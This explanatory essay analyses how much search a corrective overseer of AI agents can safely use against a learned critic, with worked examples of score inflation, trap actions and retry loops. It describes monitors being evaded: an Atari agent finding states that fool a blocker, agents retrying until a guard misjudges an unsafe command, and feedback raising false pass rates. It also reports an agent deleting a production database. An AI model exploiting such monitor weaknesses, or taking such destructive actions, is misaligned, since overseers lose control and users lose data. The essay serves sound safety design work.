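# How much search power a corrective overseer should be allowed to use

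## What a corrective overseer does and what counts as search

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files, sending messages or steering a machine. Some of these actions are hard to undo. In April 2026, a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

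Developers guard against this by placing a second component between the agent and the world to check each action before it runs. A *corrective overseer* can also replace an action it rejects with a different one. Finding the replacement often takes a search, in which the overseer compares possible actions by a score from a learned model. Because the score is only an estimate, a search that is good at finding high scores will also be good at finding actions whose scores are too high. The developer therefore has to decide how much searching to allow.

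### One guarded step

Suppose a company gives an agent access to a server and tells it to free disk space. The agent lists the largest folders, finds one full of backups and writes a command to delete it. This command, which has not run yet, is the *proposal*.

The proposal goes to the *critic*, a learned model or a prompted language model that returns a score or a verdict. Critics differ in what they are shown. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a desktop computer, provides the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action. The critic then labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. An action is unsafe if it would cause a consequential side effect beyond what the task requires, so deleting the backups is unsafe even though it frees disk space. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*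 describes a guard whose critic sees less. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands it issues) but none of the agent's own prose, because a persuasive rationalisation could sway the verdict.

If the score clears a threshold, the command runs. If it doesn't, the overseer can use a *fallback*, a fixed response that needs no search: doing nothing, stopping the agent, running a tested backup policy, or asking a person. Or it can search for a *replacement*, an action chosen for this situation, such as emptying the package cache or compressing old logs. Each action it considers as a replacement is a *candidate*, which the critic also scores. The selected action runs on the server, the agent sees the result, and the next step begins.

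The case for replacements is that refusing can also do harm. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car as it nears an obstacle at speed. The server has a milder version of the problem, since a full disk can stop the database. The paper's guardrail has three parts from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines: a safety monitor, a fallback policy, and an intervention scheme that switches between the agent's action and the fallback policy's. In the terms used above, the fallback policy searches for a replacement instead of using a fixed one. In situation *z*, it runs whichever action *a* maximises Q(*z*, *a*), a learned estimate of how far from failure the system will stay if it takes *a* and then acts as safely as possible.

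### Refusing and optimising

The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) can only refuse actions. A language model returns Allow or Block for each one. A block ends the run with no replanning, and an invalid answer, an error or a timeout counts as a block. Like any critic, the guard will make mistakes, but it judges one action per step and does not search for actions that it misjudges.

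*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes the opposite design, in which a second language model receives the request, the risky actions and an analysis of the risk, and writes the replacement itself. In the prompt's worked example, the replacement puts an electronic device on a table instead of in the microwave. Writing one replacement involves hardly any search, but an overseer that asked for two hundred and ran the one with the highest score would be a strong optimiser.

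Like every optimiser with an imperfect objective, such an overseer is subject to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that optimising a language model's output against a learned score first raised its true quality and later lowered it. The critic's score can be treated as true quality plus an error. Picking the candidate with the highest score favours those that are good, but also those whose scores are inflated by a large error. The largest such error tends to grow as the list of candidates gets longer.

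On the server, the critic may have learned that deleting backups is dangerous. A command that moves the backup folder to a scratch disk, which the server wipes every night, deletes nothing itself and frees a lot of space, but the backups are gone by morning. A critic with no such case in its training data may score this command above every harmless option. An overseer that only refuses commands will encounter this one only if the agent proposes it, but an overseer that samples enough candidates will very probably find it and run it.

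*Safety filters*, the control-theory counterparts of these overseers, have proven safety guarantees. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) shows that the guarantee holds for any fallback policy, as long as the monitor accurately predicts whether that policy will keep the system safe. Searching for high scores pushes towards the actions where that prediction is most likely to be wrong.

Anthropic's guard is harder to classify. It never picks an action, but when it denies one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path, then tries again. Together, the agent and the guard form a search that stops at the first action the guard accepts. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over; if no person is present, the process ends. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would run this way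 from August 2026. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the guard's *false pass rate*, the share of unsafe actions it accepts, was 17%. If an agent made three unsafe attempts, each with an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds a safer route, so the 43% figure doesn't estimate how often the product fails. Still, a guard's error rate on single actions understates the risk when the agent can retry.

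### From a human blocker to computed corrections

The idea of overriding a learning agent is older than language-model agents. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, to learn an Atari game without a single catastrophe. A human watched the agent play for about four and a half hours, blocked catastrophic actions and replaced them with safe ones. A neural network, the "Blocker", then learned to imitate those decisions and took over.

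In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent went on to master the game without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, the rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame, but never reached zero. The rule for replacing a blocked action differed between the games. Pong always used "Up". Space Invaders kept the agent's action but removed "Fire" from it. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until the Blocker allowed an action. The action the Blocker scored as least dangerous was always allowed, so there was no fallback. Road Runner was the only game with any search in its replacement rule and the only one with failures, but its catastrophes were also more varied, and the experiment can't separate these two possible causes.

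An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker failed when the agent found a way around it. Agents in this game often learn to die at the right moment so that they can replay part of Level 1 for extra points. The Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent had found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The corner looked unlike the Blocker's training images, and the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as randomly searching for adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a network misclassifies. They spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of twenty. The search in their experiment took place through the agent's learning over millions of frames, whereas a corrective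 overseer with a large budget can itself search within a single step.

They also calculated that labeling 120 catastrophes in Pong took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per catastrophe. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, there was only one for about every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A critic for a competent agent is therefore likely to have little data on the rare actions that matter most.

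Later work replaced the human's substitute action with a computed one. A 2018 "safety layer", for instance, computed the smallest change to an action that would satisfy a learned constraint. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most safety filters now either replace the action or project it, meaning they move it to a nearby action that passes the test. Either method can fail to find an acceptable action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that control machines, lists feasible corrective actions and a fallback for when the optimisation fails among a filter's requirements. People still have a role in these designs. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) hold that every real-world application needs a mechanism for human intervention, but they doubt that this mechanism makes an agent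 safe by itself.

### The forms that search takes

A *search budget* is the limit on the overseer's search. It can apply to several quantities:

- The number of candidates. In *best-of-N*, the overseer draws N candidates and takes the one the critic scores highest.
- Revision attempts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, let the agent revise a rejected plan up to K times, with a fresh check each time.
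- Gradient steps on the action. Where an action is a set of numbers, such as a steering angle, the overseer can calculate which small change would raise the critic's score fastest, make that change, and repeat.
- Lookahead depth, the number of future steps that a predictive model simulates. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, forecast risk over several horizons before an action runs. They use the forecast to decide whether to intervene; it becomes part of a search for a replacement when an overseer compares the forecasts for different actions and picks the best.
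- Distance from the proposal, or how different the replacement may be from what the agent asked for.

These measures of search can't be converted into one another. Ten candidates from a language model are all things the model would plausibly write, whereas ten gradient steps have no such constraint. Depending on their size, the steps may barely change the action or turn it into one that no agent or operator has ever taken. Revision attempts depend on one another, so the fifth may reflect four rounds of hints about what the critic accepts. Distance can be misleading in text, since adding one space to a command that deletes `/backup/cache` can make it delete `/backup` and `/cache`.

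Computing time is a flawed measure of search power because it counts both judging one action and choosing among several. Anthropic's critic has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first one flags. The second stage lowers the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the false pass rate on the 52 overstepping cases from 6.6% to 17%. It uses all that extra computation to judge a single action, without comparing candidates. A two-second limit also becomes looser as hardware gets faster, because the overseer can consider more candidates in that time.

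### Measuring how far selection has moved

A better measure starts from the *reference distribution*, the probabilities of the candidate actions before the critic selects among them. An action's *density ratio* is its probability after selection divided by its probability before.

Suppose the overseer asks a language model for ways to free disk space, and the model gives one of three commands each time. The critic wrongly scores the scratch-disk command highest, followed by compressing logs and then emptying the cache. The overseer draws four candidates and runs the highest-scoring one.

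| Command | Reference probability | Probability after best-of-4 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the package cache | 70% | 24% | 0.34 |
| Compress old logs | 25% | 57% | 2.3 |
| Move backups to the scratch disk | 5% | 19% | 3.7 |

The harmful command has become almost four times as likely. Best-of-N can make a command at most N times as likely, since the command has only N chances to appear. With 64 draws, the scratch-disk command would run 96% of the time.

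*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses the whole table into one number. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio, with each action weighted by its probability after selection:

KL = Σ p_after(*a*) · log [ p_after(*a*) / p_before(*a*) ]

KL is zero when selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the example comes to 0.46 nats for four draws and 2.8 for 64. Gao and colleagues use a shortcut for best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 nats for four draws. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats that expression as an upper bound, and the example falls below it. By the same formula, KL grows slowly with N. Going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 multiplies the work by sixty but raises KL only from about 6 nats to about 10.

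KL has two drawbacks as a budget. First, the same KL limit doesn't carry over between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, both when improving the output and when making it worse, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports much higher KL for a standard reinforcement-learning method than for best-of-N. Second, KL is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare disaster becomes much more likely. If selection raises the chance of a ruinous command from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and keeps the other commands in the same proportions to one another, the density ratio for that command is 100, but the KL is under 0.04 nats, less than a tenth of the figure for the harmless-looking best-of-4 above.

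Whoever installs an overseer on the disk-cleaning agent has to decide which of these limits to set, what values to give them, and what evidence to base them on. Anthropic's limits of three denials in a row and twenty in a session are a budget of this kind, and neither of its two accounts includes the measurements behind those numbers.

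## Why a wider search can choose a worse replacement

On the disk-cleaning server, a wider search inflates the winning score more and turns up rare commands more often. The choices can keep improving even as the scores become more inflated. But if the critic's largest errors are on rare commands, a wider search leads the server to run a worse command, possibly worse than with no search.

### How the top score becomes inflated

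Suppose an overseer has *n* equally good candidates, and the errors in the critic's scores are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each score is right on average, but the highest score is the one with the largest error, so it tends to be too high.

A short derivation shows how lucky that error is. Call the largest error M and take any positive number *t*. Then

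exp(*t* · E[M]) ≤ E[exp(*t* · M)] ≤ *n* · exp(*t*²σ²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, which applies because the exponential curve bends upwards. The second swaps the exponential of the largest error for the sum of the exponentials of all *n* errors, which can only be bigger, and each term of that sum averages exp(*t*²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives E[M] ≤ (log *n*)/*t* + *t*σ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when *t* = √(2 log *n*)/σ, which leaves

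E[M] ≤ σ√(2 log *n*)

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites this as a classical result, along with a lower bound that approaches it as *n* grows. At practical sizes the formula is somewhat too high. With σ = 1, the true average of the largest error is 1.54 for ten candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, while the formula gives 2.15, 3.03 and 3.72. In both sets of figures the inflation grows slowly, by less than one σ for each tenfold increase in candidates.

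Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) apply the term to best-of-N in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

### A proposed limit and its test

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on search from the inflation. They study beam search, which builds a solution step by step. At each step, it extends each of the *k* best partial solutions in *k* ways, then keeps the best *k* of the resulting *k*² candidates.

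Their model has one right candidate and *n* − 1 wrong ones. The right one is better by a fixed gap, and every score has the same noise σ. The right candidate gets one chance at a lucky error and the wrong ones get *n* − 1 chances between them, so the best wrong score rises by about σ√(2 log(*n* − 1)). It catches up with the right candidate's expected score when

*n* = 1 + exp(gap² / 2σ²)

If the gap equals σ, the limit is between 2 and 3 candidates. A gap of 2σ allows 8, and a gap of 3σ allows 91. By this formula, a modestly better critic permits a much wider search.

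The experiments used three language models of seven or eight billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, with beam widths from one to four. One scorer was perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Each model applied it to its own reasoning. The other scorer was a process reward model, a network trained to estimate whether each reasoning step is correct. The percentages are the share of questions the models answered correctly.

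| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The better scorer made search worthwhile for all three models, which is good evidence that the critic's quality matters but weaker evidence for the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure the gap or the noise separately, so they inferred the useful width from the same results that the formula is supposed to predict. The process reward model had not reached a turning point by width four, which already took about a week of computing for one subject and one random seed. The losses under perplexity are also uncertain, because Llama's 5.4-point drop is only about one and a half standard errors if the runs are treated as independent.

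### What inflated scores can and can't do

Noise of this kind can't make search worse than picking at random. Gao and colleagues worked out the case in which true quality and error are independent and normally distributed. A candidate's expected quality then rises linearly with its score, with a slope equal to the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. If both variances are 1, half of any extra score is real. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates will then score about 3.5 units above average and be about 1.8 units better than average, so it is still a much better choice than a random candidate despite its badly inflated score.

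More generally, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that a larger N never lowers the expected quality of the choice, however quality is distributed, as long as errors are independent of quality and follow a normal distribution or any other with a log-concave density.

The same holds inside the model that Dalal and colleagues use. With a gap of 2σ, their limit is 8 candidates, and a search of that size picks the right one about 71% of the time, against 12.5% for a random pick. With 100 candidates, far past the limit, it succeeds about 32% of the time, against 1%. The success rate falls because the model has exactly one right candidate however long the list gets, so every added candidate is wrong. But an overseer that draws more commands from a language model also gets more good ones. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable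 Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026), if the share of right answers stays fixed and the noise is equal, accuracy climbs towards 100% as candidates are added. So if the losses under perplexity are real, they must have another cause, such as a preference for reasoning that is fluent but wrong.

Inflation does harm when the overseer compares the winner with something outside the list, such as a fallback or a fixed threshold. Suppose all 100 candidates are unsafe, each with a true value 2σ below the passing score. Each has a 2.3% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 90%. The overseer would then run an unsafe command when it should have stopped and asked a person. Dalal and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated inflation from the top score. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score doesn't change which one wins, but it would make the comparison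 with the fallback fairer.

### When the worst errors are on rare candidates

For a wider search to choose worse commands, the critic's errors have to depend on the command. Take the disk-cleaning server again, this time with harmful commands much rarer than before. The overseer draws candidates from three types:

| Type | Probability | True value | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
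| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trap | 0.001 | 0 | 1.2 |

The critic scores 999 commands in 1,000 exactly right. The rest are traps, such as the scratch-disk command, and it scores these above everything else. It puts a random pair of commands in the wrong order only when exactly one of them is a trap, which happens in about one pair in 500, so it would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test.

If any of the N candidates is a trap, the overseer runs it. The chance of drawing no trap is 0.999^N, and the chance of drawing only ordinary commands is 0.899^N. The expected true value is therefore 0.999^N − 0.4 × 0.899^N. The last column of the next table repeats the calculation for a damaging trap with a value of −10.

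| Candidates | Average score of the choice | True value, trap worth 0 | True value, trap worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 13 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 36 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 0.37 | −5.96 |

At first the search mostly replaces ordinary commands with good ones. By 36 candidates it has almost always found a good one, and after that extra candidates mainly add chances to draw a trap. Beyond about 450 candidates, the search does worse than running the first candidate without looking at its score. The scores in the table keep rising throughout, so they can't be used to detect this decline.

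The best N also depends on how bad the traps are. With traps worth −10, it falls from 36 to 13, and searching over 36 candidates is slightly worse than not searching. If a trap were worth less than about −35, even a second candidate would lower the average. The critic's ranking is the same in all these cases, so a developer who measures how often the critic is right, but not how much harm its mistakes do, could set N nearly three times too high.

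### Which kinds of error make quality fall

Researchers measured this decline before they could explain it well. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a language model with six billion parameters, instead of people, as the "gold" judge of quality and trained smaller critics on its verdicts. Under best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the critic. They chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. On this curve, the gain disappears entirely when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Larger critics and more training data gave better results. Gao and colleagues also pointed out that independent normal noise would never produce a peak, so some other kind of error had to be involved.

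One possible explanation was *heavy-tailed* error, in which extreme mistakes are far more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues for this explanation. According to Yano and colleagues' summary, the highest scores mostly reflect the critic's errors, especially when the tails are heavy, and a KL penalty can't remove the problem.

Gui and colleagues explain why the effect of a wider search depends on the tail of the error distribution. A very high score can come from a good action or a large error. If errors are normally distributed, each further unit of error is much less likely than the one before, so an extreme score is strong evidence of a good action. When the distribution is heavy-tailed, a huge error is hardly less likely than a slightly smaller one, and an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. As N grows in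 this heavy-tailed case, the average quality of the chosen action falls back to that of a random pick. Laplace errors, whose tails shrink at a constant rate, are an intermediate case in which quality levels off without falling.

If errors are heavy-tailed but independent of true quality, the search therefore does no better than random choice as it widens, but it doesn't do worse. To do worse than random, the errors must be larger on bad actions, as in the trap example. Gui and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors have this effect if their spread is greatest where true quality is low. In one of their simulated failures, the critic still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

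Yano and colleagues give a formula for a similar case, in which the scores of right and wrong answers are both normal but have different spreads. If right answers score higher on average and wrong answers vary more, the best wrong score catches up at roughly

*n* = exp(gap² / 2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)

This looks like the limit of Dalal and colleagues, with the noise σ replaced by the difference between two spreads. When the spreads are equal, the denominator is zero and there is no crossing, which agrees with the result for equal noise. With spreads of 1.5 and 1, the crossing comes at about seven candidates if the gap is 1 and about 3,000 if the gap is 2.

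Quality can also turn more than once. Add to the disk example an excellent command with value 1 and score 1.3 that appears once in ten million draws. As the search widens, quality rises, falls as the search picks traps more often, and rises again in searches of many millions of draws. This contradicts a theorem stated by Khalaf and colleagues, that under best-of-N any bounded measure of true quality either moves steadily in one direction or turns exactly once. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker version, that as N grows, quality turns no more often than the curve that relates true quality to the rank of the score. An overseer will hardly ever search widely enough to reach a second rise, so in practice a fall is a good reason to stop.

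### How often real critics fail this way

Yano and colleagues used six highly rated reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. When that is the case, search eventually becomes harmful as the number of answers searched (N) grows, which may or may not happen at a realistic N.

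Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using a public dataset with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 pairs of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as good as the average answer. The six failures were all in one task, writing short programs. One reward model did best with two answers to choose from and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three others did worse as soon as they had more than one answer to choose from. One of these had 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem. This is the most worrying result for an overseer because commands to a server resemble programs more than answers to maths questions, although it comes from a single benchmark.

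*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider search, with N = 8,192. On grade-school maths problems, a critic with 1.4 billion parameters lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6% relative to answering without a search. Three larger critics raised it by 4%, 12% and 13% with the same N. A search over thousands of candidates can thus improve accuracy substantially if the critic is good enough for the task.

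A test with a small N can miss flaws that matter at a larger N. With 64 candidates, the chosen one comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until N approaches 1,000, so a critic that looks sound with 30 candidates may fail with 3,000. In the disk example, a sample of 100 commands would contain no trap 90% of the time.

### What theory guarantees

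Huang and colleagues also derive how much best-of-N can lose when all we know about the critic is its average error. They write ε² for the critic's mean squared error over the reference distribution. *Regret* is how far the chosen action's expected quality falls short of that of a better policy, such as one that always picks a good command. *Coverage*, C, measures how hard it is to find that policy's actions by sampling. It is the density ratio of the better policy to the reference distribution, averaged over the better policy's choices. In the disk example, good commands make up a tenth of the draws, so C is 10.

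Leaving out constant factors, the regret of best-of-N is at most

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

where R is the top of the scoring scale. The first term shrinks with N, because more candidates make it likelier that a good action is among them. The second is the price of trusting the critic. Because best-of-N makes any action at most N times as likely, the mean squared error over the chosen actions is at most N times ε², and the average error is at most the square root of that.

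The bound is lowest when N is about (R · C · log(R/ε) / ε)^(2/3). If the critic's typical error ε falls to an eighth, the best N grows only about fourfold, far less than under the exponential formula of Dalal and colleagues. Huang and colleagues allow the errors to be wherever they do the most damage, while Dalal and colleagues assume they are spread evenly. A developer who doesn't know where the critic's errors are should plan with Huang and colleagues' result, which is more cautious.

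The loss described by the error term can actually occur. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which good actions are easy to find but best-of-N still loses about √(N · ε²), up to logarithmic factors. They also show that for every N there is a problem on which best-of-N loses about ε^(2/3), whereas the unavoidable loss for any method is closer to ε. If ε is 0.01, these losses are roughly 0.05 and 0.01. Their own method, *inference-time pessimism*, achieves the lower loss.

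These are worst cases, and most critics will do better. The trap critic has an ε of 0.038, which makes the error term 0.23 at N = 36, but the loss from traps is only 0.035. When no single action is very hard to find, Huang and colleagues have a simpler rule, N ≈ C · log(R/ε), where C is now the largest density ratio instead of the average. It gives about 35 for the disk example, close to the exact answer of 36. Some of that agreement is luck, since the rule leaves out constants.

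The rule also doesn't apply to damage outside the scoring scale. The framework assumes that true quality lies between zero and R, so a developer would have to rescale everything to include a trap worth −10, which would increase ε. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) bounds best-of-N's regret in terms of win rate, which is how often one answer beats another. Win rate suits chat assistants, where people judge answers in pairs, but it suits an overseer less well because it counts a slightly worse replacement the same as one that deletes the backups.

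### Why an overseer searches at a bad moment

A system that uses best-of-N to answer maths questions searches on every question, easy or hard, but a corrective overseer searches only after the critic has rejected a proposal. If the agent is competent, rejections are rare and happen in unusual situations. As the Atari experiments showed, the critic is also likely to have the least training data for these situations.

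Traps may also be more common in such situations. Suppose they make up one candidate in 100 instead of one in 1,000, with ordinary commands correspondingly rarer. The best N then falls from 36 to 14. If traps are worth −10, the overseer does best not to search at all. Taking the first candidate averages 0.53, while searching over 13, the best number under normal conditions, averages −0.44. A budget tuned on everyday commands would therefore be too large on the steps where the overseer uses it.

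*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) offers some evidence that search suffers more in unfamiliar conditions. They compared beam search guided by a learned verifier with *repeated sampling*, which generates many full solutions. They measured coverage, defined differently from Huang's as the share of problems for which at least one solution was correct. Guided search had higher coverage with a single solution, but with 32 it had lower coverage in every setting they tried. The next table gives its lead over repeated sampling in percentage points on competition maths, for a verifier trained on final answers.

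| Problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Second-hardest level | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Second-hardest level, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Hardest level, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the verifier had discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. This happened most often when few of the candidates were good, as an overseer can expect when most of its options are unsafe. However, the comparison favors repeated sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right. An overseer can run only one action, so it would still need a critic to choose the right one. The results show that a verifier discards good options more often on hard and unfamiliar problems, but not that an overseer would do better without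 one.

Even a change in the input's layout can move the turning point. Gui and colleagues gave one reward model 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. With the question included alongside each answer, accuracy peaked at N = 64 and then barely fell, but with the answers alone it peaked at N = 4 and had dropped six points by N = 256. Removing the question but keeping the usual conversation format did not cause a clear drop, so the unfamiliar layout may have mattered more than the missing information. Something similar may happen with an overseer's critic when an agent starts using a new tool whose output looks different from anything in the training data.

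When the critic rejects a proposal, either the proposal was unsafe or the critic misjudged it. If the critic misjudged it, the overseer gives up a good action and then relies on the same critic, in the same situation, to rank the alternatives.

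## Choosing whether to block, send back or replace

When the critic rejects the disk-cleaning agent's command, the overseer has four options. It can use a fallback, such as leaving the disk alone. It can ask a person. It can return the command to the agent with a reason and let it try again, up to K times. Or it can generate its own candidate commands and run the one with the highest score.

Using a fallback or asking a person involves no search against the critic. Running the top-scored candidate does, and this is the search that found the traps. "Revise until it passes", as with Anthropic's guard, is also a search against the critic, because the agent keeps writing commands until the critic accepts one, which may be an unsafe command that the critic has misjudged.

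### Revising until something passes

Let *p* be the share of the agent's attempts that are safe, *t* the true pass rate (the share of safe attempts that the critic accepts) and *f* the false pass rate. A single attempt puts a safe action on the server with probability *tp* and an unsafe one with probability *f*(1 − *p*). Its total chance of passing is *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If attempts are independent and the overseer runs the first one that passes, then after up to K attempts

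P(a safe action runs) = (*tp* / *s*) · [1 − (1 − *s*)^K]

P(an unsafe action runs) = (*f*(1 − *p*) / *s*) · [1 − (1 − *s*)^K]

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves the first formula for a system that draws a batch of candidates and submits a random one of those that pass. Submitting the first candidate that passes gives the same result, because the candidates arrive in random order.

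The bracket is the chance that anything passes, and the fraction in front is the share of passing actions that are safe or unsafe. Because K appears only in the bracket, allowing twenty attempts instead of one doesn't change how likely an accepted action is to be safe, but it makes it much more likely that an unsafe action runs. The next table uses a critic with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 and compares results when 5% of the agent's attempts are safe and when 60% are.

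| Attempts allowed | *p* = 5%: safe runs | *p* = 5%: unsafe runs | *p* = 5%: nothing passes | *p* = 60%: safe runs | *p* = 60%: unsafe runs | *p* = 60%: nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86.0% | 54.0% | 4.0% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 35.9% | 47.0% | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 30.6% | 64.5% | 4.9% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% |

With *p* at 60%, the chance of an unsafe action never exceeds 7%, and a few retries are very useful. With *p* at 5%, the same critic lets an unsafe action through about 65% of the time after twenty attempts. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) measure a critic's quality by *t* − *f*, which is 0.8 in both cases. In their analysis, the loss from accepting the first action that passes also depends on *p*, so a critic that scores well on this measure can do badly where safe actions are rare.

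Lowering the false pass rate *f* to 1% would cut the unsafe share of accepted actions from 68% to 17% at *p* = 5%. Asking the critic several times and taking a majority vote may not lower *f*, though. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote over nine calls accepted slightly more wrong answers on those problems than a single call did (53.4% against 50.7%). Nine calls did improve the results on a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less.

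### When another attempt is worth making

If *p* were known and constant, there would be no reason to stop after any particular number of attempts, because each new one would have the same odds of ending in a safe rather than an unsafe action, *tp* to *f*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 60% these odds are 13.5 to 1, so another attempt is worthwhile if the harm from an unsafe action is less than 13.5 times the benefit of a safe one over the fallback. At *p* = 5% the odds are about 1 to 2, so the harm must be less than about half that benefit. Losing the only backups is far worse than a full disk, so the overseer should not allow any retries in that case.

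A limit in between makes sense because the overseer doesn't know *p*, and each rejection is evidence that it is low. Suppose that half of the rejected proposals come from situations with *p* = 60% and half from situations with *p* = 5%. The odds for the first revision are then 4.3 to 1. After three failed revisions, there is a 90% chance that *p* is 5%, and the odds for the next attempt are about even. If an unsafe action does twice as much harm as a safe one does good, the overseer should allow two revisions but not a third.

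*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies the related problem of dividing a fixed number of attempts among many tasks. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p* and the checker is perfect, the probability that attempt *k* + 1 is the first to solve it is *p*(1 − *p*)^*k*. This is highest when *p* is 1/(*k* + 1), so the best plan gives few attempts to tasks that are nearly certain or nearly hopeless. On the hardest set of tasks, a rule that used a related model's past results raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. Without such information, no rule Bae tested beat giving each unsolved task one attempt in turn. The gain also almost disappeared when the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers.

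Anthropic's limit of twenty denials per session is shared across steps, so one hopeless step could use it up. Bae tested maths, code and formal proofs, and makes no claim about learned critics. Still, the study suggests that a developer would gain more from recording which kinds of rejected action agents manage to repair than from a cleverer retry rule.

Planning an overseer around the average *p* would also overestimate how much retries help, because some problems are much harder than others. In Iyengar's data, one model solved maths problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96% of them, but they solved only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

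### What a rejection teaches the agent

These formulas assume that attempts are independent, but an agent that learns why each command was rejected will change what it tries next. Its next command may be safer, or it may only be more likely to pass the overseer's check.

With *p* = 5% and five independent attempts, an unsafe action runs 36% of the time. If feedback raises *p* by 15 percentage points with each attempt, that chance falls to 23%, and a safe action runs 69% of the time instead of 17%. If *p* stays at 5% and feedback instead raises the false pass rate by 10 percentage points with each attempt, an unsafe action runs 73% of the time. The critic's pass rate rises with each attempt in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell them apart.

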